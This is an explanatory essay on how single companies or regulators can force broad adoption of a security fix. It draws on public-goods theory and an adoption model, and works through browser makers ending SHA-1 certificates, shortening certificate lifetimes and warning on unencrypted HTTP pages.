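# How single companies and regulators can impose a safety technology on everyone, and how often this could work for AI

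## Why some fixes need everyone, and when one actor can decide for all

Many safety improvements face a broad-adoption problem, meaning that they protect people only once many independent parties have each chosen to adopt them. For example, the mathematics behind web encryption existed long before most websites used it, and each website owner decided separately whether to adopt it. Occasionally, one organisation can decide for everyone by setting a rule, because the others cannot easily do without it. Such an organisation is called a chokepoint actor. A browser maker can play this role for websites, an app store for app developers, and the regulator of a large market for the companies that sell there.

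The problem bears on the hope that AI will invent such fixes. Suppose developers confine a powerful AI system to science and engineering, so that it can design a stronger cipher or a cheaper test for dangerous DNA but does not run companies, lobby governments or persuade people. It might well invent a good fix, but someone else would have to put it into use. Engineers who write internet standards have met the same difficulty with human inventions. The IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* says that "a protocol might as well not exist if it is not used".

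### Inventing takes one, adopting takes many

Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, and one person's use leaves no less for anybody else. This tempts people to free ride, leaving others to provide the good. The standard theory assumed that the amount of the good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. Under the best-shot rule, the amount the whole community enjoys equals the largest single contribution, so one good effort serves everybody. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest, as with a chain or a dyke.

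*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applied this thinking to problems that states share, from deflecting asteroids to eradicating polio. In Barrett's scheme, some goods need only a "single best effort" from one state or a few, while others depend on the states that contribute the least.

Polio involves both a problem one actor can solve for everyone and a problem that needs every country. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett recalls that the March of Dimes, a private American organisation, funded the research behind both polio vaccines. Once somebody knew how to make them, the whole world could use them. Eradication needs every country, because a disease that still circulates in one country is not eradicated. Even the successful campaign against smallpox nearly failed, although Barrett puts the benefit of eradicating it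 at about $1.35 billion a year, for a one-off extra cost of roughly $100 million. Countries gave little beyond what the World Health Organization's assembly obliged them to give.

Hirshleifer's theory predicts that, compared with the standard case, free riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. A party that slacks on a weakest-link good lowers the total to its own level and suffers for it, whereas with a best-shot good everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed this prediction.

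Weakest-link problems arise for a different reason, which Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes for computer security. Suppose a city wall is only as good as its lowest stretch. Nobody gains by building high alone, so a range of outcomes is stable, including one in which nobody builds. If the builders' costs differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the height for the whole city. Adding builders makes the wall less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom the work is very expensive. If each of a thousand parties independently adopts a fix with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them adopt it is about 37%.

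Few real fixes are pure weakest links. For example, a website that encrypts its pages protects its own visitors even if other sites don't. Still, the difference between fixes that need everyone and fixes that one actor can supply suggests where AI research would help. Barrett's condition for a lone supplier is that the benefit to the country that gains most exceeds the entire cost of the good. That country will then probably pay for it, or at least somebody will. AI that makes invention cheaper makes this condition easier to meet. It does much less to bring in the last reluctant clinic or web shop, unless it invents a cheaper way to comply.

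### Why nobody wants to go first

People who are neither selfish nor lazy may still hold off on adopting a technology because too few others use it. Many technologies have network effects, meaning that each user benefits more as others join. The first owner of a fax machine, for example, had nobody to send a fax to. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models this problem for security technologies. Each user i pays a fixed cost cᵢ to adopt and receives a benefit bᵢ(A), where A is the set of users who have adopted. The benefit never falls as A grows. Users can see what others have done and lose nothing by waiting.

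Adoption then spreads only if users can adopt in an order where each one gains more than the cost of adopting, given those who have already adopted. If nobody is willing to go first, nobody adopts, even where a large group would gain by adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

For their illustrations they borrow a curve with diminishing returns. If a fraction x of all users has adopted, each adopter gets

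B(x) = ln(1 + (eᴹ − 1)·x)

where M is the benefit once everybody has joined. Adoption looks after itself as soon as B(x) exceeds the cost c, and solving for x puts that tipping point at (eᶜ − 1)/(eᴹ − 1). Take M = 3 and c = 2. A third of all users must then adopt before the rest follow of their own accord. Halve the cost to 1, and the tipping point drops to 9%.

Authentication, or proving who sent a message, has the additional problem that an unsigned message isn't necessarily forged. Suppose Bob can check email signatures and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she hasn't adopted signatures, and Bob usually can't tell which is the case. If he accepts unsigned mail, he loses the main benefit of the system, but if he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who hasn't adopted signatures,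 which early on is nearly everyone.

Ozment and Schechter list six remedies. A government can mandate adoption by everyone, or only by a group large enough to push the technology past its tipping point. Developers can bundle it with something people already want, or design it to be useful within a single organisation. Early adopters can agree to move together, and somebody can subsidise adoption.

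The case histories of SSH and HTTPS show how much adoption depends on the details of a technology. SSH, a tool for giving commands to a distant computer, spread easily. It worked much like the insecure tools it replaced, and an organisation got nearly the full benefit by switching its own machines. HTTPS, the encrypted and authenticated form of the protocol that carries web pages, spread less successfully. Visa and Mastercard required it of online merchants, and it became common among merchants and banks, but adoption stalled elsewhere. In 2006 the web had fewer than 300,000 of the certificates that HTTPS needs, against 40 million registered names under .com alone.

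Ozment and Schechter rejected the first remedy, writing that "global mandates are not a viable option". They argued that the United States could not impose a protocol outside its borders, and that its official policy was to look to the market anyway. Those reasons apply to governments, but not to a private company whose software already runs both inside and outside the country. Browser makers later came close to a global mandate by showing warnings on unencrypted pages.

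### Where chokepoints come from

Companies can gain that kind of power partly because global networks tend to grow hubs, for reasons Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence*. Newcomers connect where many users are already connected. Operators save money by routing traffic through a centre. Central players also learn more than the rest, which attracts more partners. Hubs are then hard to displace, because a challenger must offer something better and also persuade many users to switch at the same time.

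Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, and the banks came to depend on it.

Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can limit or penalise others' use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. They study states that use these powers against adversaries, and argue that such a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions capable of using that authority. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT, so they could shut others out of it. American authorities could extract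 information from internet companies on American soil, but had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut other states off.

The theory needs some adjustment to fit safety fixes. The owner of a hub can act without a state behind it, and it demands that others adopt something. A regulator may not need a hub if companies cannot do without the market it regulates. When that market is the European Union's, its influence on conduct abroad is called the Brussels effect. Farrell and Newman treat this market power as separate from control of a hub. They also say their argument should not apply to commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no network infrastructure.

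### The five conditions

From this material one can draw up five conditions that decide whether a chokepoint actor can solve a broad-adoption problem.

- Reach: enough of the parties depend on the actor. A shop that wants to take cards has little choice but to follow the card companies' rules.
- Automatic enforcement: the rule takes effect without inspectors or lawsuits. A station turnstile stays shut for a passenger without a ticket.
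- Cheap compliance: the parties can do what the rule asks at modest cost. Buckling a seat belt takes a couple of seconds.
- Costly exit: a party that dislikes the rule loses a good deal by leaving. Closing a Facebook account is quick, but the friends stay behind, and Farrell and Newman see in this a reason why less intrusive rivals have struggled.
- Willingness: the actor wants the change, and goes on wanting it after the complaints start. A landlord could fit better smoke alarms in every flat, but the landlord would pay for them and the tenants would get most of the benefit.

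A company whose cooperation a fix depends on may not be willing to give it, and its place in the network is not enough to tell whether it will. Ozment and Schechter report a dispute over one such case. In 2006 VeriSign ran the registry of .com names and was also a certificate authority, a body that issues the digital certificates by which websites prove their identity. DNSSEC, a scheme for signing the entries in the internet's directory of names, needed VeriSign's cooperation to work properly for .com, but it could also have replaced some of what certificate authorities sold. Two computer scientists, Christof Fetzer and Trevor Jim, argued that VeriSign would therefore be reluctant to deploy it. Ozment and Schechter thought the conflict might be smaller than it looked, because competition had already driven the price of the simplest certificates down to $20 and VeriSign said that its real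 business was vouching for legitimate companies.

### A small model

A single website that faces a browser warning is enough to show how most of the conditions fit together. The site adopts the fix if

B + s·d·V ≥ C

B is the site's own gain from adopting, and C is the cost. V is what all its visitors are worth to the site, s is the share of them whose browser shows the warning, and d is the share of those visitors whom the warning deters. A site that refuses to adopt therefore loses s·d·V.

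Let B = 100, d = 0.3, V = 2,000 and C = 500, in any currency. Without a warning the site sets a gain of 100 against a cost of 500 and does nothing. If half its visitors use the warning browser, refusal costs it 300, and 100 + 300 still falls short of 500. Rearranging the inequality gives the share at which the site gives in:

s = (C − B)/(d·V) = 400/600 ≈ 0.67

A browser maker with two thirds of the visitors can force the change alone, and two makers with a third each can force it together.

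Cheaper compliance lowers the bar quickly. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold moves as follows.

| Cost of compliance (C) | Share of visitors needed (s) |
|---|---|
| 700 | 100% |
| 500 | 67% |
| 300 | 33% |
| 200 | 17% |
| 100 | 0% |

If adoption costs the site more than 700, no browser could get it to adopt, even one that every visitor used. At a cost of 100, the site adopts without any warning. An actor with modest reach can therefore compensate by giving away tools that cut the cost. A weak warning is hard to make up for. If it deters only one user in ten, the site loses at most 200 by refusing, so at a cost of 500 it will still refuse, whatever the browser's share.

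Small sites are harder to persuade. A site whose visitors are worth 500 instead of 2,000 can lose no more than 150 to the warning, so at a cost of 500 it never adopts. If the cost falls to 200, it adopts at the same two-thirds share as the larger site did before. Where a fix depends partly on the least protected party, these small parties may decide the result, and lowering the cost is a more reliable way to get them to adopt than threatening them with the loss of visitors, since they have few to lose.

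The inequality does not depend on what other websites do, so a site loses the same amount by refusing whether or not they adopt. The penalty therefore gives even the first adopter a reason to move, which is how a chokepoint actor gets around the bootstrapping problem. Reach enters the formula as s and cheap compliance as a low C. Automatic enforcement lets the same penalty fall on every site at once, and costly exit is the reason for assuming that s stays the same when the warnings begin.

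That last assumption can fail. If irritated visitors switch to a browser without warnings, s falls and the pressure falls with it. Displacement, the movement of risky activity to places the chokepoint actor does not control, is an old problem. Farrell and Newman note that Germany responded to Britain's control of the undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. Barrett describes a similar effect in pollution control, where countries that clean up raise their own industries' costs and so push some dirty production abroad.

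The model also takes the warning as given, so it leaves out the browser maker's motives and mistakes. A website's calculation is the same whether the company wants safer users or a rule that happens to hurt a competitor, and its threshold for complying is the same whether the rule is wise or foolish. Ozment and Schechter cite a result by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner that a technology can spread through a network even when society would be better off without it. When thousands of parties decide separately, the early ones may discover a fault in time to warn the others, whereas a chokepoint actor can deliver the same fault to all of them in a single software update.

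## Browser makers against weak website certificates

In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry group in which certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers set common rules, recommended that CAs stop using SHA-1, an ageing method of protecting website certificates against forgery. Three years later CAs were still selling SHA-1 certificates, and the browser makers began to force those certificates out of use. The browser makers then sought a new limit on how long a certificate may last. They lost the vote on it, but about six months later one of them imposed the same limit alone.

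### What a certificate signature does

A browser that connects to a bank needs proof that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The website sends a certificate, a small file that ties its domain name to a public key, and the browser uses that key to check that the site holds the matching secret key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the signature if it can trace it to a CA in its root store, the list of CAs that the browser or operating system trusts. Almost any CA on the list can issue certificates for any domain name.

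The companies that keep the main root stores, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), therefore decide which CAs browsers trust. Browsers show an error message for a certificate from any other CA, so few website owners would buy one.

A CA signs only a short fingerprint of the certificate, computed by a hash function. The hash function SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. If two different files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. With an ideal 160-bit hash, finding a file that matches an existing certificate takes about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts. Finding any two files that match each other takes only about 2⁸⁰, because n files form roughly n²/2 pairs and any pair might match. Cryptographers call such a match a collision, and they had known since 2005 that SHA-1 was considerably weaker than its designers intended.

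An attacker needs only a collision, two certificates with the same fingerprint, to forge a certificate. The attacker prepares the pair, gets a CA to sign the harmless one and copies the signature onto the other. Researchers did this in 2008 with MD5, the hash function that most certificates had used before SHA-1. According to Cloudflare's *SHA-1 Deprecation* (2015), they forged an intermediate certificate, which lets its holder sign further certificates, so they could have impersonated any domain.

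A bank that bought a stronger certificate gained little, because an attacker needed only one CA that still signed with SHA-1 and a browser that still accepted the result. This made SHA-1 much closer to a pure weakest-link problem than encryption is. In the model above, the site's own gain from adopting (B) was close to zero.

### Why no CA wanted to stop first

CAs also had a commercial reason to wait. Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, wrote in August 2014 that a CA that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates was "just giving customers to any other CA that will". He was posting on a mailing list of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Refusing would not have made anyone safer, because the customer would have bought the same weak certificate from another CA.

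A CA lost nothing by ignoring the 2011 recommendation, so this trap remained. Google's records suggested that the problem was getting worse. SHA-1 certificates valid beyond the start of 2016 made up 9.6% of the certificates Google saw from 2012 to 2013, and about 14% of those it saw from 2012 to 2014. Roughly a dozen organisations had issued 92% of these SHA-1 certificates, and even though they were so few and could meet in the same forum, they had not managed to stop together.

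Microsoft was the first to set hard dates. In November 2013 it announced that CAs in its root store would have to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by January 2016, and that it would reject the remaining ones from January 2017. Sleevi thought Microsoft had left itself so much room to change these dates that CAs did not take them seriously.

### Chrome brings the penalty forward

Google's solution was to start penalising websites more than two years before the deadline, very mildly at first. Chromium's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), published on 5 September, set out how Chrome would mark sites that used SHA-1.

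| Version of Chrome | Certificate expires in 2016 | Certificate expires in 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|
| 39 (November 2014) | No change | Lock with a yellow triangle |
| 40 (after the holidays) | Yellow triangle, if it expires in June or later | Blank page icon, as on an unencrypted site |
| 41 (2015) | Yellow triangle | Lock with a red X, and "https" struck through in red |

The warnings came first for certificates with the latest expiry dates, which would have prolonged the problem most. A site that wasn't ready to switch could keep SHA-1 for another year without any warning if its certificate expired by the end of 2015. Complying was also cheap. Sleevi expected most respected CAs to replace SHA-1 certificates for free.

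People who worked for CAs objected. One argued on the mailing list that a collision is dangerous only when a CA signs. Once CAs stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates in January 2016, the old ones would be safe until they expired, because forging a match for an existing certificate was still far from feasible. The argument is mathematically correct, but Sleevi replied that a browser can't reliably tell when a CA signed a certificate. CAs regularly entered false issue dates, sometimes for innocent reasons and sometimes to get around browser checks. Doug Beattie, another participant, complained that website operators had little time to react. Sleevi thought nine months was plenty, and noted that some CAs were still arguing for a date of 2020 or later.

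In autumn 2015, academic researchers estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $100,000 in rented computing (Dark Reading, 2016). The forum was then considering a motion from Symantec, at the time a CA, to allow new SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016 for a few very large customers. The forum withdrew the motion after the estimate appeared, according to CIO's *Mozilla mulls early cutoff for SHA-1 digital certificates*. Microsoft had been among the motion's endorsers, which suggests that the CAs were right to doubt Microsoft's dates.

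Certificate authorities mostly stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for the web in January 2016. Removing support from browsers was harder. Some offices and schools run appliances that intercept every connection and present their own certificates. Where these used SHA-1, a strict browser would have blocked the user from the entire web. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* records that this caused trouble in January 2016. Mozilla later introduced the final block gradually, to a growing share of users.

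In 2014 Google's engineers said that the web should move away from SHA-1 before anyone demonstrated an attack in public. It did so with only weeks to spare. Google scheduled Chrome's block on SHA-1 certificates for January 2017, and Microsoft planned to follow in February. On 23 February researchers from Google and CWI Amsterdam, a Dutch research institute, published the first practical SHA-1 collision. Firefox's block reached its last users the next day. Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) put the affected share of web traffic at well under 0.1%.

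### How 0.8% and 35% can both be right

Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (October 2016) reports that SHA-1's share had fallen from 3.5% in May to 0.8%, as measured by Firefox telemetry, the usage data that copies of the browser send back. Softpedia's *Firefox 51 to show "Untrusted Connection" error for sites using digital certificates* (2016) describes the 0.8% as a share of all encrypted traffic and puts the previous year's share at over 50%, a figure that does not appear in Mozilla's announcement.

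A month later Venafi, a company that sells tools for managing certificates, reported that 35% of websites still used SHA-1. It had examined more than 11 million publicly visible sites.

These figures count different things. Mozilla counted connections, so a site with a million visits weighed a million times as much as a site with one. Venafi counted sites, and gave a neglected server the same weight as a large bank. Venafi itself said that the most popular sites had mostly moved. If both figures described the same set of sites, the average SHA-1 site would have had about one sixty-seventh of the traffic of the average other site:

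(0.8/35) ÷ (99.2/65) ≈ 0.015

That is entirely plausible for the web, where a few sites get most of the visits. Venafi's estimate of 61 million websites using SHA-1 is less reliable, because the company applied its 35% figure to all 173 million active websites in another firm's survey, as if every one had a certificate.

A later Venafi survey, covered in BetaNews' *One in five websites uses insecure SHA-1 certificate* (2017), still found SHA-1 on 21% of sites. The model predicts that some sites with few visitors will be slow to switch. These sites hardly affect other people's safety, because a browser that refuses all SHA-1 signatures from public CAs can't be fooled by a forged one, however many servers still use SHA-1. A handful of browser makers could therefore solve the problem without waiting for millions of website owners to act.

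The fall in traffic does not show how much Chrome's warnings contributed, because the ban on new certificates and the ordinary expiry of old ones also reduced it. Still, three years of recommendations without a penalty had brought no visible decline.

Some use of SHA-1 moved beyond the browser makers' control. Firefox continued to accept SHA-1 certificates that traced back to a root the user had added manually, so companies could keep using them on internal networks. Mozilla allowed this deliberately but urged those companies to migrate.

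### People with old phones

Some devices, including computers running early versions of Windows XP and some Android phones less than five years old, could not read certificates that used SHA-2, the family of hash functions that replaced SHA-1. In late 2015 Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of many sites, tested the browsers of its 2.2 billion monthly visitors and found that 1.69% did not support SHA-2. More than 37 million people would therefore be unable to open a site that had only a SHA-2 certificate. The share without support was 0.74% in the United States, 6.08% in China, 5.39% in Cameroon and 5.25% in Yemen.

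When Mozilla moved its own website to SHA-2, Firefox downloads dropped because people with old browsers could no longer reach the download page.

Cloudflare proposed to serve SHA-2 certificates to modern browsers and SHA-1 certificates to older ones. It built this for its paying customers, and together with Facebook it asked the forum to create a special class of SHA-1 certificate for sites that could show they would serve it only to older browsers. Twitter backed the idea. Böck (2015), in *CloudFlare and Facebook propose to delay SHA1 deprecation*, treated the proposal as a threat to a settled plan, and Softpedia later wrote that the industry had largely ignored it despite its merits.

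The proposal looks better for 2017 than for 2016. Once modern browsers reject SHA-1, a forged certificate can deceive only people with old devices, who would otherwise have no encrypted access. During 2016, however, modern browsers still accepted older SHA-1 certificates, and every new one that a CA signed gave an attacker another chance to forge one with a false date. The browser makers avoided that risk, but some people who had no say in the decision lost access. The condition of cheap compliance covers only what a rule costs website owners, so a rule can meet it even if visitors in Cameroon lose access.

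### A lost vote and Apple's decision

SHA-1 took so long to disappear partly because some certificates had lifetimes of five years or more. The forum limited new ones to 60 months in 2012, 39 months in 2015 and 825 days in 2018. Browser makers wanted even shorter lifetimes, because a certificate records who controlled a domain on the day of the check, and a former owner may still hold a valid one after selling the domain. CAs can revoke certificates, but browsers typically don't check for revocation. CAs could also reuse an old check for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a mistake might last four and a half years.

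In 2019 Sleevi proposed a limit of 398 days. Under the forum's rules, a ballot needs yes votes from two thirds of the CAs that vote yes or no, and from a majority of the certificate consumers, which are browser makers and other software suppliers. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* records that the certificate consumers voted 7 to 0 in favour. Among the CAs, 11 voted yes, 20 voted no and 2 abstained, so the proposal fell ten votes short of the 21 it needed from them.

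Many customers replaced their certificates by hand and did not want to do so every year (Goodwin, 2020, *Certificate Lifetimes Reduced to One Year*). As in the SHA-1 years, a customer who disliked one CA's demands could also go to another, which is why Sleevi called CAs "a fungible commodity".

Apple then acted without the forum. On 3 March, its representative Clint Wilson (2020) announced in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* that Apple's operating systems would not accept certificates issued on or after 1 September with a lifetime of more than 398 days. CAs could still sell longer-lived certificates, but iPhones and Macs would reject them from the first day. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla wrote that she would have preferred the forum to decide, but that the change was already under way. The Chromium project changed its code to match. On 16 July the forum passed ballot SC31, which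 added Apple's limit to the common rules.

The model helps explain how one company could do this with far less than two thirds of the web's visitors. That threshold assumed a warning that deters 30% of the people who see it. When a device refuses the connection outright, d is close to 1, and with the other numbers unchanged the share of visitors needed falls to 400/2,000, or 20%. Few people would give up an iPhone because of a rule on certificate lifetimes. The CAs had voted against the rule, but Apple applied it to all of them at once, so none could lose customers to a more lenient rival, as they might have if they had moved alone.

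Beattie, who worked for a CA, questioned whether Apple was right. He doubted that the danger from former domain owners was realistic, because so many things would have to go wrong together, and asked whether anyone had ever carried out such an attack. He also asked for a published security analysis that CAs could show their customers.

### Forty-seven days

Five years later Apple proposed a much shorter limit, this time in the forum. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 CAs voted in favour, none voted against and 5 abstained, while certificate consumers voted 4 to 0 in favour. The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. From then on, a CA may reuse its check of who controls a domain for only 10 days.

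Of the 20 CAs that voted against a 398-day limit in 2019, six later voted for a 47-day limit: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. Entrust, SECOM and TWCA went from voting no to abstaining. The other eleven do not appear in the later count under their old names, so the membership had also changed.

One explanation is that the CAs expected to lose anyway. In March 2020 Beattie wrote that the changes seemed to be coming whether or not the forum agreed. He suggested publishing a schedule that would cut lifetimes to four months over five years, so that everyone could prepare. Google then spent years saying it wanted 90-day lifetimes. Ristić (2025), in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, wrote that in 2020 the CAs "had no choice", and that everyone had known a further cut was coming. A CA that expects to lose gains little from voting no, and may get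 a slower timetable by taking part.

But the CAs' interests had changed too. More customers now used software that renews certificates automatically. The CA DigiCert charged by annual subscription, and it told customers in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson 2025) that replacing certificates more often would cost them nothing extra. DigiCert also sells automation tools, so it stands to gain from shorter lifetimes. The ballot also went through several versions that incorporated comments from CAs and their customers.

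The vote does not show which CAs were persuaded and which were resigned, because both would vote yes. Most likely, Apple's earlier decision had already settled that lifetimes would keep falling, and the negotiation was only about how fast. If force had played no part, at least a few CAs would probably have voted against a limit eight times stricter than the one that 20 CAs had rejected. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026), on a narrower matter of validity periods, also passed without opposition, and four of the five CAs that had abstained in 2025 voted for it.

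Some of those who abstained gave reasons in Wilson's (2025) thread, *Voting Period Begins*. Japan Registry Services was unsure that websites could keep to the timetable, and IdenTrust doubted that shorter lifetimes improved security for certificates that also verify a company's identity. Ristić did not oppose the change, but he thought the software for automatic renewal was still poor and expected some companies to move internal systems to private CAs, which the forum's rules do not cover.

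AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes a warning from TWCA, a Taiwanese CA, that sites which failed to automate certificate renewal might go back to unencrypted pages. Browsers show only a subtle warning on an unencrypted page, but a full-page error when a certificate has expired. For the owner of a small site who has forgotten to renew, removing encryption could be the quickest way to get visitors back.

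## Marking unencrypted websites as insecure

Chrome used to display an unencrypted page with a neutral icon. In 2017 Google began replacing that icon with warnings, which it strengthened over nine years, and since October 2026 Chrome has required the user's permission before opening such a page. Over much the same period, almost all web browsing moved to HTTPS. Website owners also had other reasons to switch, some of them older than the warnings, so this is a less clear case of one company changing the whole web than it appears.

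### What an attacker can do to an unencrypted page

A web page reaches its reader through other people's equipment, such as a café's Wi-Fi router and the networks of several internet providers. If the page travels over plain HTTP, whoever controls any of this equipment can read or change it without the browser detecting it. HTTPS hides the page's contents, lets the browser detect any change and proves that the server belongs to the domain. Felt, Barnes and colleagues write in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that the push for HTTPS followed public reports of tampering and surveillance. In one case they cite, the American phone company Verizon inserted tracking codes into its mobile customers' web traffic.

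Opening an unencrypted page can be dangerous even if the page contains nothing secret. If someone in the café opens a recipe over HTTP, an attacker on the same network can send back a different page, perhaps with a fake login form or code that exploits a flaw in the browser. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) says that software for such hijacking is easy to get, and that attackers have used unencrypted connections to break into people's devices. One unencrypted visit among a thousand encrypted ones is enough to expose someone. People often don't notice that visit, because many sites keep an old HTTP address that forwards to the encrypted site in a fraction of a second.

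### From a label to a permission prompt

In January 2017, Chrome began showing "Not secure" in the address bar of any HTTP page that collected passwords or card numbers, and Firefox introduced a similar warning at about the same time. Google had warned website owners of its change four months earlier, in Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016), and said it planned to mark all HTTP pages eventually. Google extended the label to every HTTP page on 24 July 2018, as WP Tavern's *Google Chrome Rolls Out “Not Secure” Warning for Plain HTTP Sites* (2018) reported.

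People overlook a label in the address bar. It also appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have acted, and it never appears during a quick redirect. In 2022 Google therefore added an optional setting called "Always Use Secure Connections". With this setting on, Chrome tries HTTPS first. If that fails, it shows a warning before loading anything over HTTP, and the user can go back or continue.

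In 2026 Google turned the setting on by default, first for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing and then for everyone. Google announced the final step on 21 October, according to ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026). Safari, Firefox and Edge offered similar warnings only as an option.

According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, permission for a site lasts 15 days and every visit renews it, so someone who opens the same site each week may see the prompt only once. Users can switch the setting off, and companies can exempt particular sites. By default, Google exempts private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use for their settings page. Compliance was hardest for these sites because many networks use the same address and nobody owns it, so no certificate authority could check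 who controls it.

The prompt also discourages sites from dropping encryption when a certificate expires, which the Taiwanese certificate authority TWCA had feared some would do. If a site does this now, new visitors to the unencrypted site get a prompt, and anyone who follows an HTTPS link gets an error page, because Chrome does not fall back to HTTP in that case.

### Why the strictest step came last

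In 2016, Emily Schechter of Chrome's security team explained why Google was moving slowly, in a passage quoted on audacious.blog. Studies had found that people do not read a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and that they become blind to warnings they see too often. HTTP was then so common that putting Google's strongest warning on it would have taught people to click through the warning.

Thompson and colleagues report, using Google's own figures, that HTTPS accounted for around 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and for 95–99% around 2020, and that the share has largely levelled off since. For someone who opens 100 pages a day, a prompt for every HTTP page would have meant 60 interruptions a day at 40% HTTPS. At 95% it would mean five, and most of those disappear if Chrome remembers the answer. Nearly all the prompts would be false alarms, since most unencrypted visits pass without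 an attack. People are more likely to take such a warning seriously if they rarely see it.

The maker of a browser used worldwide also has to allow for the countries where HTTPS is least common. In February 2017, HTTPS made up 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in the United States, but only 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Page loads are a rough measure, though. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who read the same nine unencrypted Google search results. One opens each result in a new tab, so the encrypted Google page loads only once and HTTPS makes up 10% of the page loads. The other returns to Google after each result, and HTTPS makes up 50%.

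Google hesitated to introduce a universal prompt even with HTTPS at 95%. An earlier post from the company, quoted in OSnews' *Chrome*, said that 5–10% of traffic remained on HTTP and that the web wasn't "quite ready." The largest part of the remaining HTTP traffic was visits to private addresses. Counting only public sites raises the 2025 HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows, and the public-site share exceeds 99% on Android and Mac.

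Google then tried the prompt for public sites on a small percentage of Chrome users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Warnings were even rarer in the 2026 rollout. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* quotes Google's finding that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week and less than 1% saw three or more, with even lower rates on phones. These figures support the claim that the prompt is rare, but they don't measure how many people turn back when they see it.

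This complicates the adoption model, in which a site loses the same amount by refusing whatever other sites do. If people learn to ignore frequent warnings, each site that refuses to encrypt makes the warning slightly less effective for all the others, and a browser maker can use its harshest penalty only after most sites have switched. The 2026 prompt may bring in the last few percent, but it couldn't have started the web's move to encryption.

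### How much the warnings contributed

HTTPS use was growing quickly before Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites as insecure. Felt and colleagues measured it until February 2017, a few weeks after the first label, and by then most desktop browsing in Chrome and Firefox already used HTTPS. Among 100 popular non-Google sites, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default had risen from 24% to 44% in a year.

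Some owners may have moved early because of Google's announcement in September 2016. In three scans of about a million websites, HTTPS was available on 30% in April 2016, 34% in October and 40% the following February, so growth rose from about 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points a month. But a site with HTTPS available can still serve its pages over HTTP, and Chrome labels those pages. The share of sites that used HTTPS by default went from 5% to 8% to 10%, or about half a point a month in both periods. (One passage of the paper gives the last figure as 17%, but its tables have 10%.) These figures are too coarse to show whether the announcement had a small effect or none.

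Complying was becoming cheaper and easier at the same time. Certificates could cost hundreds of dollars a year, and someone had to install and renew them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, issues them for free and automates installation and renewal. Felt and colleagues report that it had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Its service is close to a best-shot good, since every website could use one organisation's work.

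Google and other browser makers also encouraged encryption in other ways. From 2014 Google's search engine ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher, although Google called this "a very lightweight signal". Browser makers also began to reserve new features for encrypted pages, and in April 2016 Chrome stopped giving HTTP pages the user's location. Felt and colleagues credit such HTTPS-only features, along with public demand, for the growth of HTTPS among popular sites. For smaller sites they credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which had begun to support HTTPS. Their study measured adoption but did not test its causes, so these explanations are their informed judgement.

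Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, looked more closely at small sites. They scanned a million websites in August 2017 and found HTTPS on 60% of the 10,000 most popular and 45% of the rest (the paper also gives this second figure as 40%). Over the following months, they opened accounts at large hosting companies to see what a customer had to do to get HTTPS.

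| Host | How a customer got HTTPS | Less popular sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 81% |
| Google | Free, automatic on some services | 59% |
| OVH | Free and automatic | 49% |
| Hetzner | Free on request | 43% |
| GoDaddy | For a fee on most plans | 24% |
| None (self-hosted) | Owner arranges everything | 25% |

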